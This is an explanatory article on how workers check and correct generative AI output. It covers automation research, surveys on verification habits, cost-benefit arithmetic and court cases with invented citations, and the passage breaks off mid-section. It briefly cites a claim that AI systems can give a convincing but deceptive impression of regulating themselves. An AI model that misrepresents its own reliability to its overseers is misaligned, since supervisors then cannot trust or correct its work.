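# Checking and correcting AI output at work: who does it, how thoroughly, and how it fails

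## What checking AI output involves and why it goes unseen

Checking AI output means finding out whether text, figures or analysis from a generative AI system are fit to use, and correcting them if they are not. It has become part of ordinary jobs as people use chatbots and writing assistants to draft letters, summarise reports and prepare analyses. Much of the theory that helps explain it comes from older research on people who supervised machines in process plants and cockpits.

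Suppose a director is going to meet a city official about a bus contract. The director's assistant gives a chatbot a sixty-page committee report and some press articles, asks for a two-page briefing, and has one within a minute. Before the director can use it, someone has to compare it with the report and the articles to check that it is accurate, complete and fit for the meeting (verification). Someone has to fix any problems by editing the text, prompting again or redoing the passage (correction). And a named person has to accept responsibility for the final briefing (sign-off).

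Verifying, correcting and approving AI output often overlap in practice. If the chatbot wrote a correction, that needs verification too, and an employee may approve the whole document simply by pressing send. It still helps to distinguish the steps, because each can fail alone. A careful reader can spot a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong figure, and a director can sign two pages that nobody has checked against a source. Offices often use the term "human in the loop" when a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect, but the term doesn't specify how closely that person reads it.

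*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, uses the term "release work" for the effort that makes an AI draft safe to send to a client. Interviewees said drafts became valuable mainly once they could assemble something safe to send. Their effort had shifted from producing text to being able to answer for it. They set points at which someone had to verify the output, reconstructed where claims had come from, and kept some tasks away from the AI. They repaired drafts that did not fit local circumstances, and some abandoned a draft when repairing it took too much work. Because these are workers' own accounts, they are good evidence of what the job involves but weaker evidence of how well the workers did it.

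### Errors on the page and errors against the source

The bus briefing could go wrong in several ways, and they differ in what the assistant needs in front of her to notice them.

| Error | In the bus briefing | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A reference to a 2024 audit that never took place | Only in a search for the audit |
| Wrong fact | A subsidy of £4.2 million where the report has £2.4 million | Only against the report |
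| Omission | No mention that the committee postponed its vote | Only against the whole report |
| Faulty inference | Passenger numbers fell after a fare rise, so the fare rise drove people away | Partly on the page; the report's pages on roadworks settle it |
| Unsuitable tone | "The city's failed scheme", in a paper the official may see | On the page, to a reader who knows the meeting |

The assistant can at least point to a wrong fact, such as the subsidy, and search the report to check it. References take longer to check than they seem to, because a real reference can mislead as badly as an invented one. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), a survey of researchers, one respondent complained that AI used for related-work analysis "even generates its own information that isn't associated with the referenced papers". Searching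 for the titles won't reveal this, because the papers exist, so the checker has to open and read them.

Omissions take the most work to find, because even a careful line-by-line check of the output won't reveal them. The assistant can discover that the briefing leaves out the postponed vote only if she reads the sixty pages or already knows what is in them, and she asked for a summary to avoid reading them.

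Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Majorities expected it, at least sometimes, to get facts wrong, make things up, contradict experts, make typing and grammar errors, and ignore instructions. None of these is clearly an omission, though the questionnaire may not have included omissions as an option. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check at least some of the time, for instance by comparing the result with other online resources. That method works tolerably for finding errors such as a wrong date, but it hardly helps with finding omissions such as a missing vote.

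All of this measures what people believed in spring 2025. Kelley and colleagues treat it as well documented that all current models make errors, regardless of developer, but measured error rates for 2026 models on ordinary office briefings are hard to find. Such a rate would help an employer decide how much checking is worth paying for. It would help the assistant less, because even if she knew that one briefing in twenty had a wrong figure, she would not know whether hers did.

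### Why checking is unlike writing

A checker has no clear point at which to stop, unlike someone writing a briefing from the report, who stops when she has covered what she set out to cover. After finding four errors, the checker cannot tell whether there is a fifth, because a page with no errors left looks the same as a page with errors she has missed. She usually stops when she runs out of time or feels she has done enough.

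Errors are also harder for her to spot in a chatbot's text than in a colleague's draft. When a junior colleague is unsure of something, the prose tends to show it, because the paragraph is vague or a figure is missing. A chatbot's wrong paragraphs can be as smooth as its right ones, so she cannot use smoothness to decide where to look, though she may well go on treating it as a sign of care. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, describes the difficulty of supervising a system that can give a convincing but deceptive impression of regulating itself. A supervisor who discovers this distrusts the output but still cannot see the flaws straight away.

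Unspecific suspicion of AI output creates a verification burden, which is the time and mental effort that checking the output takes from the person responsible for it. Hallsworth connects this burden with a study of 1,488 workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group, who claimed to have identified a phenomenon they named "AI brain fry". The evidence is not settled, and Hallsworth reports it as a claim. But the mechanism is plausible, because someone who is suspicious without having a particular error in mind has to be wary of the whole page.

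People who check AI output may also remember less of the material than if they had done the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cited research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have processed it for meaning. She wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so well designed that he could take it in without thinking. If her speculation applies to the briefing, an assistant who found the postponed vote in the report herself would probably still remember it on Thursday, when the director rings with a question, while one who read a tidy summary might not. The second assistant would also have less to check the next output against, since she checks partly from memory.

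Some people lack the knowledge to check AI output. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* distinguishes two problems this causes. A manager without legal training may not know what a sound contract clause looks like, and so cannot judge the one the AI produced. When the clause later causes trouble, the manager may not recognise that it has failed, or be able to work out why.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

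Bainbridge's paper is the best-known account of how automation itself produces such people. It is five pages long and covers industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft. Its argument, supported by scattered studies, runs roughly as follows.

Designers automate what they can because they think the human operator is unreliable and inefficient, and they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. Most of the work left is monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

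Taking over from automatic equipment requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge described experienced operators who could move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. After a long period of watching automatic equipment, a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced. Knowledge also depends on use, because people easily recall what they use often, and they build this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Yet operators take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average at that point.

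The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that understanding and must make decisions with very little information.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments found that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In offices, the comparable difficulty comes from volume and deadlines. Bainbridge concluded that the watching has to be left to an alarm, then asked who would notice when the alarm broke. The deeper problem is that the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". He must judge whether the automatic system is doing the job well, although the company installed it because it does the job better than he does.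 He cannot follow its decisions as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If his judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is not clear why it should be good enough to approve them.

Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get no practice from the work itself. She also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

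Research on how people monitor automated systems is now dominated by two terms, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually been right. Bainbridge described much the same thing when she wrote that operators will not monitor equipment effectively after it has run acceptably for a long time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the suggestion leaves out. A complacent assistant never opens the committee report, while one with automation bias opens it, sees £2.4 million, and assumes the chatbot must have had a later figure. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate, and in an office they will often occur together.

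In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, respondents who thought generative AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of placing high trust in its results, compared with those who thought it not useful. The estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from about 8 to 54), and trust may lead people to find the tools useful just as easily as the reverse. Still, the result bears on complacency, because the people most inclined to use these tools are likely to be the least inclined to doubt them.

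### Woods and the power to overrule

Bainbridge's operator lacks the means to check. The engineer David Woods asked whether someone who had the means would be free to act on what they found. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), he imagined a computer consultant of the kind that AI developers were then building. The machine runs the session. It requests data from the user and offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. The developers consider it a success if its solutions are usually correct. The user's role is to fetch the data and filter out the bad solutions.

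The user is responsible for the outcome and formally has the authority to override the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority was real. The user can only accept or reject the machine's answer, which creates what he called a responsibility/authority double bind. Some users may respond by rejecting every answer, perhaps after finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others may stop deciding and always accept the answer, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. Woods contrasted this with referring a case to a human specialist, who normally takes over both the authority and the responsibility, whereas a user who consults a computer remains responsible.

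He wrote that "very little is known" about what affects people's ability to filter another decision maker's solutions. He distinguished between how well a person can tell right solutions from wrong ones and how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting one. An assistant who sends back twice as many drafts as her colleague may be stricter without being any better at picking out the bad ones. Working out one's own answer and comparing it with the machine's looks reliable, but then the person has done the job anyway. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Four decades later, Kelley and colleagues similarly wrote that little is known about how people check generative AI in everyday settings.

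A chatbot is less rigid than Woods's consultant because the assistant can do more than say yes or no. She can change one sentence, ask for the passage a figure came from, or have the draft redone. The double bind returns when nobody has allowed time for this. If the director has ordered everyone to use the chatbot because it is fast, she has to justify an hour spent rewriting its briefing, but she also has to answer for any error she lets through. Woods preferred machines that comment on a person's plan, warning them and reminding them of what they may have overlooked. The assistant would be working in roughly that way if she wrote the briefing herself and then asked the chatbot what she had missed.

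### The control room and the office

This applies less directly to office work, because Bainbridge was writing about processes that keep moving while the operator thinks. A briefing doesn't change while an assistant checks it, so the assistant can reread it, leave it overnight, or ring the committee clerk. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers" and that they do worse under pressure. An assistant with a free afternoon therefore has a large advantage over a plant operator, but most of that advantage disappears when there are eight briefings to clear before noon.

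"Impossible task" is also too strong a description of much office checking. Anyone can look up a subsidy in a report, whereas an operator can't recompute a controller's decisions as fast as the controller makes them. The task does become impossible when the firm uses AI because there is too much material for anyone to read, or because the analysis is beyond anyone on the staff. Then the checker, like the operator, can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

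In other ways the office is worse off than the plant. Bainbridge's remedy for failing attention was an alarm, which abnormal temperatures or pressures can set off in a plant. Nothing similar sets off an alarm when a briefing gives the wrong subsidy. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. Fluent text can hide a gap in the evidence in a similar way. Feedback is also poor, since the assistant may learn of the error she missed on Thursday, from an annoyed director, or never learn of it. If skill grows only through use and feedback, she could check briefings for years without getting much better at it.

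The loss of practice carries over most directly. An assistant who used to write briefings knows where a postponed vote tends to be buried in committee reports, but a successor who has only read the chatbot's versions may not. If the models improve, errors become rarer. That is good for the director, but it brings the checker's job closer to the one Bainbridge described, with long stretches when nothing is wrong and an occasional serious fault.

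### How the work disappears

If the assistant catches all the chatbot's mistakes, the director gets two accurate pages that look as if the chatbot had made none. Checking is therefore a clear case of hidden labor, which is necessary work that job descriptions, time records and productivity figures leave out.

Sociologists studied unseen work well before generative AI. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, finished artifacts or a changed state of affairs, and which indicators count depends on the setting and can be negotiated. Their examples included domestic service, where the worker becomes a "non-person", and work that recedes into the background. According to a summary of the article by the podcast Talking About Organizations, people may see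 the product and overlook the worker, see the worker and overlook what she produces, or see neither. Star was also concerned, according to the summary, that managers seeking efficiency would focus on what they could observe and measure, and design computer systems around that.

Checking is hard to see because office work is usually judged by the finished document. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how workers use AI, describes how people assume that if a document is adequate, someone adequately did the work behind it. When AI changed the effort behind a document without changing the document, workers could describe the change as efficiency rather than concealment. These accounts come from recruited participants reporting on themselves, so they don't show how common this is. The same assumption can also hide extra effort. An assistant who spends an hour checking a two-page briefing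 against the original report can end up with the same two pages as if she had not checked at all, so finding out how long checking takes requires asking workers or watching them.

An employer could ask staff to record their checks, but this may bring closer surveillance as well as recognition. Nurses had to weigh the two when they began to classify and record their care, much of which hospital records had long included in the cost of the room. Any care the new categories left out became even easier to overlook. Records are also weaker evidence of careful checking than they seem. Plants used to make operators log instrument readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

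## Deciding what to check and how deeply

Checking takes time whether or not it turns up an error, and few offices can check every AI output in full. Someone has to choose which outputs to check and how far to go with each. Cost-benefit reasoning gives a simple rule for this choice. A check pays when

chance of a consequential error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

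A consequential error is one that would do real damage if it got through, so most typing errors don't count.

### Working the rule with numbers

Suppose an analyst at a consultancy uses a chatbot to draft two-page client briefings. Five percent of the drafts contain a consequential error, a half-hour check catches 60% of those errors, and each catch saves the firm $2,000. The check is then worth 5% × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60 on average. The analyst's time costs $80 an hour, so the check costs $40 and the firm gains an average of $20 per briefing.

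The answer depends heavily on the 5% error rate. If only 2% of drafts contain a consequential error, the same check is worth $24 but costs $40, so the firm loses $16 each time. The break-even rate is about 3.3%. An analyst who believes the rate is 2% will stop checking, and if it is really 5%, the firm forgoes $4,000 over 200 briefings.

He is unlikely to learn the true figure from experience. If 5% of drafts contain errors and he catches 60% of them, his checks find an error in only 3% of briefings, so he has a 54% chance of finding none in the first twenty. He could reasonably conclude that the chatbot is more reliable than it is. Once he stops checking, he will hear about errors only when a client complains.

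Changing the other terms can also reverse the answer. If the check catches less than 40% of consequential errors, it no longer pays at these stakes. That could well happen when the likely errors are omissions and the analyst reads only the draft. A large enough loss makes a check worthwhile even when errors are very rare. If one briefing in a thousand contains a pricing error that would cost $200,000, the half-hour check is worth $120. Knowing that a system is usually right is therefore not enough reason for a manager to skip the check.

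The analyst can decide how deeply to check by applying the same rule to each extra stretch of time. Suppose five minutes spent on the figures catches 25% of consequential errors. That costs $6.67 and is worth $25. The remaining twenty-five minutes raise the catch rate to 60%, which is worth another $35 and costs $33.33, so they are barely worthwhile. A further half hour with the full source documents might raise the catch rate to 75%, but that is worth $15 and costs $40, so he should stop before then. If an error would cost $10,000 rather than $2,000, the extra half hour is worth $75 and he should continue.

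These numbers are invented, and most employers would struggle to supply real ones. The only figure they can easily look up is the hourly cost of staff, which is a reason to check less.

### How workers choose

In practice, people make this choice quickly and without figures. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific, all of whom used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described real tasks they had done with AI, said whether they had thought critically about each, and explained why or why not. They reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples the researchers kept, or 59%.

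In this study, critical thinking includes setting goals and refining prompts as well as checking output. Before asking participants about their own critical thinking, the researchers showed them examples, such as verifying the accuracy of code, which may have led some to report more of it. All the data are self-reported, and 72% of the participants were under 35.

For each task, the participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression). The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output. Workers' general trust in generative AI had no detectable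 effect in the same model. People seem to decide whether to think critically task by task, according to how good they think the AI is at each one.

Checking less is sensible if people's confidence in the AI is accurate. Someone who trusts a chatbot to make an email sound more professional, and sends the result after a glance, is probably right to do so. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the outputs were correct, so their result cannot show how often people were wrong to skip a check. They also found only a correlation, and examining outputs critically may itself lower people's confidence in the AI.

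The obstacles workers described match the terms of the rule fairly well. The counts below come from free-text answers, so they probably understate how common each obstacle is.

| Obstacle to critical thinking | Workers who mentioned it (of 319) | Term it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, or reliance on it | 83 | Chance of an error |
| Difficulty inspecting the answer, for instance through lack of subject knowledge | 58 | Chance of catching it |
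| A task that seemed trivial | 55 | Loss avoided |
| Lack of time | 44 | Cost of the check |
| AI output that was secondary to the worker's goal | 14 | Loss avoided |
| Checking that seemed to be someone else's job | 11 | Loss avoided, as the worker sees it |

Under the rule, whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. One sales representative in the survey used AI to save time because they had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job, and wrote that this left little room "to ponder over the result". Checking took time the representative needed to meet the quota, while the employer and the customer would probably bear much of the loss from an error. A check can therefore be worthwhile for the firm but not for the worker who has to do it. By contrast, a worker who used ChatGPT to help write pharmacist training records double-checked them because an error could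 have led to suspension. Of the 319 people surveyed, 116 mentioned avoiding bad outcomes as a reason for thinking critically.

Lee and colleagues also warned against thinking critically only when the stakes are high, citing Bainbridge on skills that fade without use. Checking a trivial memo can therefore have value beyond catching an error, because it keeps up the checker's skill and gives her some evidence of how often the AI is wrong.

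The US general public gives similar reasons. Kelley and colleagues asked people whether, why and how they check AI results, for personal tasks as well as work, and received 890 valid answers. Only 13% said they always checked, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. Some of those who didn't check thought their tasks weren't important enough. Others trusted the AI, sometimes because they believed it had access to the entire internet. Others thought checking would cancel out the time they had saved. A few had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results.

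Lockey and Gillespie (2025) reported in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure comes from their survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, part of the larger study *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). A research partnership between the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG Australia funds Lockey's position.

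The 66% is compatible with the 75% who told Kelley's team that they check at least sometimes, because the surveys covered different populations and a person who checks nine outputs and sends the tenth unread belongs in both groups. The 66% counts people who have ever used AI output without evaluating it, so it doesn't measure how much output goes unchecked. Some of these people may have been right to skip the check because the output was trivial. Still, the figure shows that an employer cannot assume its staff evaluate everything they use. Lockey and Gillespie also reported that training is associated with more critical engagement and fewer errors, but that less than half of employees said they had received any training or policy guidance.

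### Why suspicion is a poor trigger

Some people save effort by checking only when something looks wrong. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question on checking said they check results that look suspicious or absurd, or that contradict what they already know. One respondent said company policy required checking every response, and then described using another tool on the ones "that seem suspect".

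It makes sense to check output that looks suspicious, but a lack of suspicion is a weak reason to skip a check. Suppose the analyst has a hundred briefings, five of which contain a consequential error. Ten look odd to him, and one of the five errors is among them. Checking those ten costs $400 and saves $1,200 on average. The other ninety still contain four errors, so the chance of an error in each is 4.4%, barely below the original 5%. A half-hour check on any one of them saves $53 on average and costs $40, so he would be wrong to skip them because nothing looked odd.

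Suspicion would work much better if most errors looked wrong. If four of the five errors were in the odd-looking briefings, the chance of an error in each of the others would fall to 1.1%, and he could reasonably leave those unchecked. But many of the errors that matter don't look wrong, like the wrong subsidy and the missing vote in the bus briefing. Kelley and colleagues warned that people who wait for suspicious results before verifying may skip verification when an output contains only errors that are hard to detect. If better models make fewer but subtler mistakes, suspicion will become a worse guide to what to check.

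Whether people suspect an error also depends on what they know. One of Kelley's respondents didn't always double-check answers on subjects they knew well enough to judge, and otherwise looked the information up. That policy is sound for people who judge their own knowledge correctly. A novice who checks only when an answer contradicts what he knows may miss errors because he knows too little to notice them. Some workers in the study by Lee and colleagues accepted AI output by default because they doubted their own ability, for example to compose a legal letter. Asking someone qualified to check the letter would have helped them more than rereading it themselves.

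People may be less suspicious of AI output that looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% of them produced artifacts, such as documents, code or interactive tools. In these conversations, users were more likely than in the others to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (by 14.5 points), but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or question the model's reasoning (by 3.1 points).

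These users put extra work into saying what they wanted, so they don't seem to have been lazy. They were also more likely to refine the result over several exchanges. Across the whole sample, conversations with such refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about the model's reasoning, so one would have expected these users to question it more.

Anthropic also offered explanations other than polish. People may build artifacts for purposes where factual precision matters less, such as designing a screen layout, or they may check the work outside the conversation, where Anthropic cannot see it, by testing the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The differences are fairly small, and another version of Claude classified the conversations. The findings are consistent with the idea that people question work less when it looks finished, but they don't establish it.

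### Deciding before the output arrives

Since the look of an output is such a weak guide to whether it is right, it makes sense to decide beforehand how deeply to check it, based on what people know about the task. Some workers do this by choosing which tasks to give the AI. Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025), in *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, surveyed 66 employees of Argonne National Laboratory in the US in 2024 and interviewed 22 of them. The employees mostly used chatbots for emails, reports and other text in a standard format. They usually had the content already and wanted help with tone or structure, so they could easily tell whether the result was right.

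Many of them wanted help extracting findings from large bodies of text, such as the scientific literature, but hesitated because they expected invented facts and citations. In the terms of the rule, they preferred tasks where a check took little effort and was likely to catch an error. The small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria that kept some tasks away from AI may have reasoned similarly. But the temptation to use AI for tasks that take a lot of effort to check is strong, because those are often the tasks where it saves the most time. One team at Argonne collected 313 responses from staff about a safety incident and used the laboratory's own chatbot to help identify themes. Someone would have to read the responses to find out whether the chatbot had missed a theme.

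The interviews also give a reason not to leave the decision entirely to individuals. Overreliance worried 21% of the survey respondents, but participants who felt they understood how generative AI works worried about other people's overreliance, not their own. Wagman and colleagues didn't test whether this confidence was justified. If it is common, general warnings against overreliance may have little effect, because readers will assume they are meant for someone else.

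Organisations can instead settle the depth of checking for a whole type of work. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied how eight organisations, some in regulated fields and some not, put a human in the loop, and found three recurring arrangements:

- **AI recommendation:** the AI produces an output and the person who will use it verifies it. The analyst who checks a chatbot's draft briefing works this way.
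- **AI-supported work:** people do the core of the work and the AI contributes within structured checkpoints. The analyst might build a pricing model himself and ask the AI to look for mistakes at two agreed stages.
- **AI-led workflows:** the AI carries out a sequence of steps, while people supervise at set gates and deal with exceptions. A system might sort customer emails and draft replies, with a person approving any refund above a certain amount.

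Ozturk and Hartzel linked six characteristics of a task to the arrangement that organisations regard as workable for it, and argued that this explains why uniform oversight fails. The cost-benefit rule also implies that oversight should vary by task, depending on how often the AI gets that kind of task wrong, whether a reviewer could spot the error, how much harm a missed error would do and how long a check takes.

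The value of checking depends on the task. If 2% of the customer emails go to the wrong queue, each mistake costs $5, and a reader would notice nine out of ten mistakes, checking an email saves 9 cents on average. A one-minute check costs $1.33 at $80 an hour. Reading every email would therefore waste money, but supervising a $200,000 pricing decision as lightly would be reckless. A policy that tells staff to "review all AI output" doesn't help them decide how closely to check either one.

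Eight organisations are a small sample, and an arrangement that managers find workable may still let many errors through. In an AI-led workflow, whoever decides where to put the human checks is guessing where errors will occur, often before the system has processed any real work. If the guess is wrong, the checker may never see the faulty cases. The firm can test the guess cheaply by having someone read a random sample of the output. Reading fifty emails takes about fifty minutes and costs $67. A sample of that size is enough to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 20%, but far too small to tell 2% from 3%.

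## Assigning the check to junior or senior staff

After deciding how closely to check a piece of AI output, a firm has to choose who checks it. The person who prompted the chatbot can check the result, a junior employee can check it and a senior one sign it, or the senior can do all the checking. If none of them does, the recipient finds the errors. These people differ in what an hour of their time costs, how well they know the subject and the job, and how much they would learn from checking.

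### When the author checks

The simplest arrangement is for the person who used the AI to check its output. According to Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, the accounting firm KPMG holds every professional responsible for the output of their AI assistants and requires a human to review any output it uses for business.

The author is often a sensible choice to check the output. The consultancy analyst knows what the client asked for and which documents he gave the chatbot, and he probably still has them open. He also doesn't have to explain the job to a second person.

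However, he also wants to be finished with the work he is checking. If he used the chatbot because he didn't know the subject, he still doesn't know it when he checks. And if he misunderstood the client's request and put the misunderstanding into his prompt, the briefing will match what he asked for and look right to him. Enrico Palmerino, the founder of the accounting software company Botkeeper, told Accounting Today that when a correction would take five to fifteen minutes, users more often than not left the error uncorrected. His company had recently stopped having people review its software's decisions, so he has an interest in this view, but he was describing what he had seen before that change.

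Many small firms have no senior reviewer, so whoever produces the work has to check it. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* reports on interviews with 27 workers at 21 businesses in 2023. The people who used the AI tools were often also responsible for the quality of what clients received, the firm's reputation and the delivery date. The paper notes that one worker can do all the work of releasing the output without coordinating with anyone.

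Someone in this position has a stronger motive to check than the sales representative with a daily quota, because she may lose the client herself, but she may not know enough to spot the errors. Some of the workers compared the output of several tools as a kind of second opinion. This works less well for the errors they complained about most, such as those involving local regulations and market norms, because tools trained on similar text may have the same gaps. A small firm may do better to pay an outside accountant or lawyer to read the few documents in which an error could ruin it.

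### When a junior checks and a senior signs

Larger firms can have several people review AI output in turn. Accounting Today reported that at the accounting firm RSM, the person who used AI to produce recommendations on compliance controls reviews them first, followed by a senior on the project and then a manager, director or partner. Papers on tax positions also go to tax experts, who know the law and so may notice when an argument makes no sense.

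Splitting the check between junior and senior staff gives the slow work, such as opening every source, to the junior, whose time costs less. The senior adds judgement and knowledge of the client, and the junior can learn from what the senior changes.

Two checks can catch far more errors than one. Suppose an analyst catches 60% of the consequential errors in a briefing and a partner would catch 80%. If they miss errors independently, only 8% get past both (0.4 × 0.2). But the errors the analyst missed are probably the well-hidden ones, and the partner may read quickly because she knows he has already checked. If she catches only a quarter of what he missed, 30% get through. The analyst may also check less carefully because he knows the partner will read the briefing after him, which would let even more through.

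A partner may not know that she is reading AI output. In *GPT in the Loop*, Yang, Allen and colleagues describe an experiment they ran in June 2023 with 45 managers from a consulting firm. Two master's students, working as junior analysts, wrote four research briefs without AI and then revised each one with ChatGPT 3.5. Managers who weren't told which versions were AI-assisted couldn't tell them apart, while those who were told rated the AI-assisted versions more favourably. Managers also expected junior analysts to work faster when they knew the analysts were using ChatGPT.

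The experiment suggests that a senior who wants to read AI-assisted drafts more closely depends on juniors to identify them. Juniors may have reason not to disclose AI use if doing so brings a shorter deadline, which would also leave them less time for checking. The managers strongly preferred that juniors disclose their use of ChatGPT but were hesitant to disclose their own. The experiment tested whether managers could recognise AI assistance rather than whether they could find errors. It was also small, the managers had signed up for training in generative AI, and the model is now old.

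In two US federal courts in 2025, the senior check never took place. A law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case, without permission and without telling anyone. On June 30 an early draft of the opinion appeared on the docket, the court's official record of the case. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors that defence lawyers had reported. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, credited quotations to decisions that didn't contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cases.

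Three weeks later, a similar failure occurred in Mississippi. A law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, which the court issued on July 20. The order referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case, according to Bloomberg Law.

Judges Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) each wrote that drafts in their chambers normally went through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but that the draft in question had reached the docket without that review. These accounts come from the people responsible, and neither letter explains how an unreviewed draft was docketed. If the accounts are accurate, a more skilled reviewer would have made no difference, because nobody had to confirm that a review had happened before a draft was docketed.

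Neals had banned his staff from using generative AI for research or drafting, but only orally. He put the ban in writing and strengthened the review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach a printout of every cited case to the final draft. The printouts make an invented case hard to overlook, because there would be nothing to print, but they are less useful for catching a draft that misdescribes a real case.

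Some firms also rely on juniors for advice on controlling AI errors, since juniors often know new tools better than their managers. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes research in which Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues argue against this. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 78 consultants with one or two years' experience who had just used GPT-4 in an experiment to solve a business problem for a fictional clothing retailer. They asked the consultants what challenges AI might create in their work with managers, and how to deal with those challenges.

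To reduce inaccuracy, the juniors proposed training users to validate results and using AI to improve what people had written rather than to write from scratch. The researchers considered these tactics inadequate because the juniors lacked a deep understanding of what the technology could and couldn't do, focused on changing people's routines rather than the design of the system, and thought about single projects rather than the whole firm or its suppliers. AI experts would instead have leaders choose uses in which some errors are acceptable, and would prefer models that link to their sources. Warwick Business School lists further recommendations from the research, including a way for staff to report incidents and work with developers to flag misleading outputs.

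The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the juniors' position may explain some of their answers. A second-year consultant can decide to check a figure but can hardly choose the firm's AI supplier. The researchers compared the juniors' proposals with expert advice but did not test which would catch more errors. A source link shortens a check but doesn't replace it, so the two kinds of control work better together. A senior who lets juniors design the check is likely to get only the kind of control that juniors can carry out.

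### When a senior checks everything

A firm could avoid these problems by having its most experienced people do the checking. Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong, both business school academics, argue in *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) that verification "cannot be treated as a junior task". They write that the checker must understand the work well enough to challenge it, and that firms are tempted to pass the job down or reduce it to a click because such people's time is expensive. Their piece presents no data.

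Whether Fahn and Gong are right depends on how much an error would cost. If it would cost $2,000, the analyst's half-hour check gains the firm $20 on average. Suppose the partner's half hour costs $120, at $240 an hour, and catches 80% of the consequential errors. Her check would then lose the firm $40 on average. If an error would cost $20,000, the analyst's check gains $560 and the partner's gains $680. The partner is the better choice when an error would cost more than $8,000. Fahn and Gong also say that firms should direct scarce expertise to the outputs where errors would cost most. This is easier to defend than a rule that juniors should never check, because a junior can compare a subsidy with the figure in a report as well as anyone.

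Senior staff also run out of time. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes a new division of labor in organisations. "Content creators" who know how to prompt AI tools produce proposals and reports, sometimes on subjects they have no expertise in. They send these to "content reviewers", subject experts who must correct the errors, improve the quality and give final approval. A creator can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the reviewer needs hours to read, correct and rewrite it.

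Tate and Yang say that creators used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and reviewers about 20%, but that reviewers now do more than 80%. Some reviewers cannot keep up and have to "let it go". Tate and Yang drew on a panel discussion for business students and conversations with organisations, and did not measure a sample of workers, so the percentages are best read as an impression of how the work has changed.

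A reversal like this could happen even if each report took no longer to review than before. Suppose a report once took the creator eight hours and the reviewer two. If the creator now needs half an hour and the reviewer still needs two hours, the reviewer does 80% of the work. Volume is the larger problem, because a creator who spends an eight-hour day on such reports can send out sixteen, which would take 32 hours to review.

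This shift can be measured in software, because online code platforms record who writes and who reviews code. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects before and after June 2021, when the code-hosting site GitHub released a preview of its AI coding assistant, Copilot. Outsiders can submit changes to open-source projects as pull requests, which experienced contributors review before the changes become part of the software.

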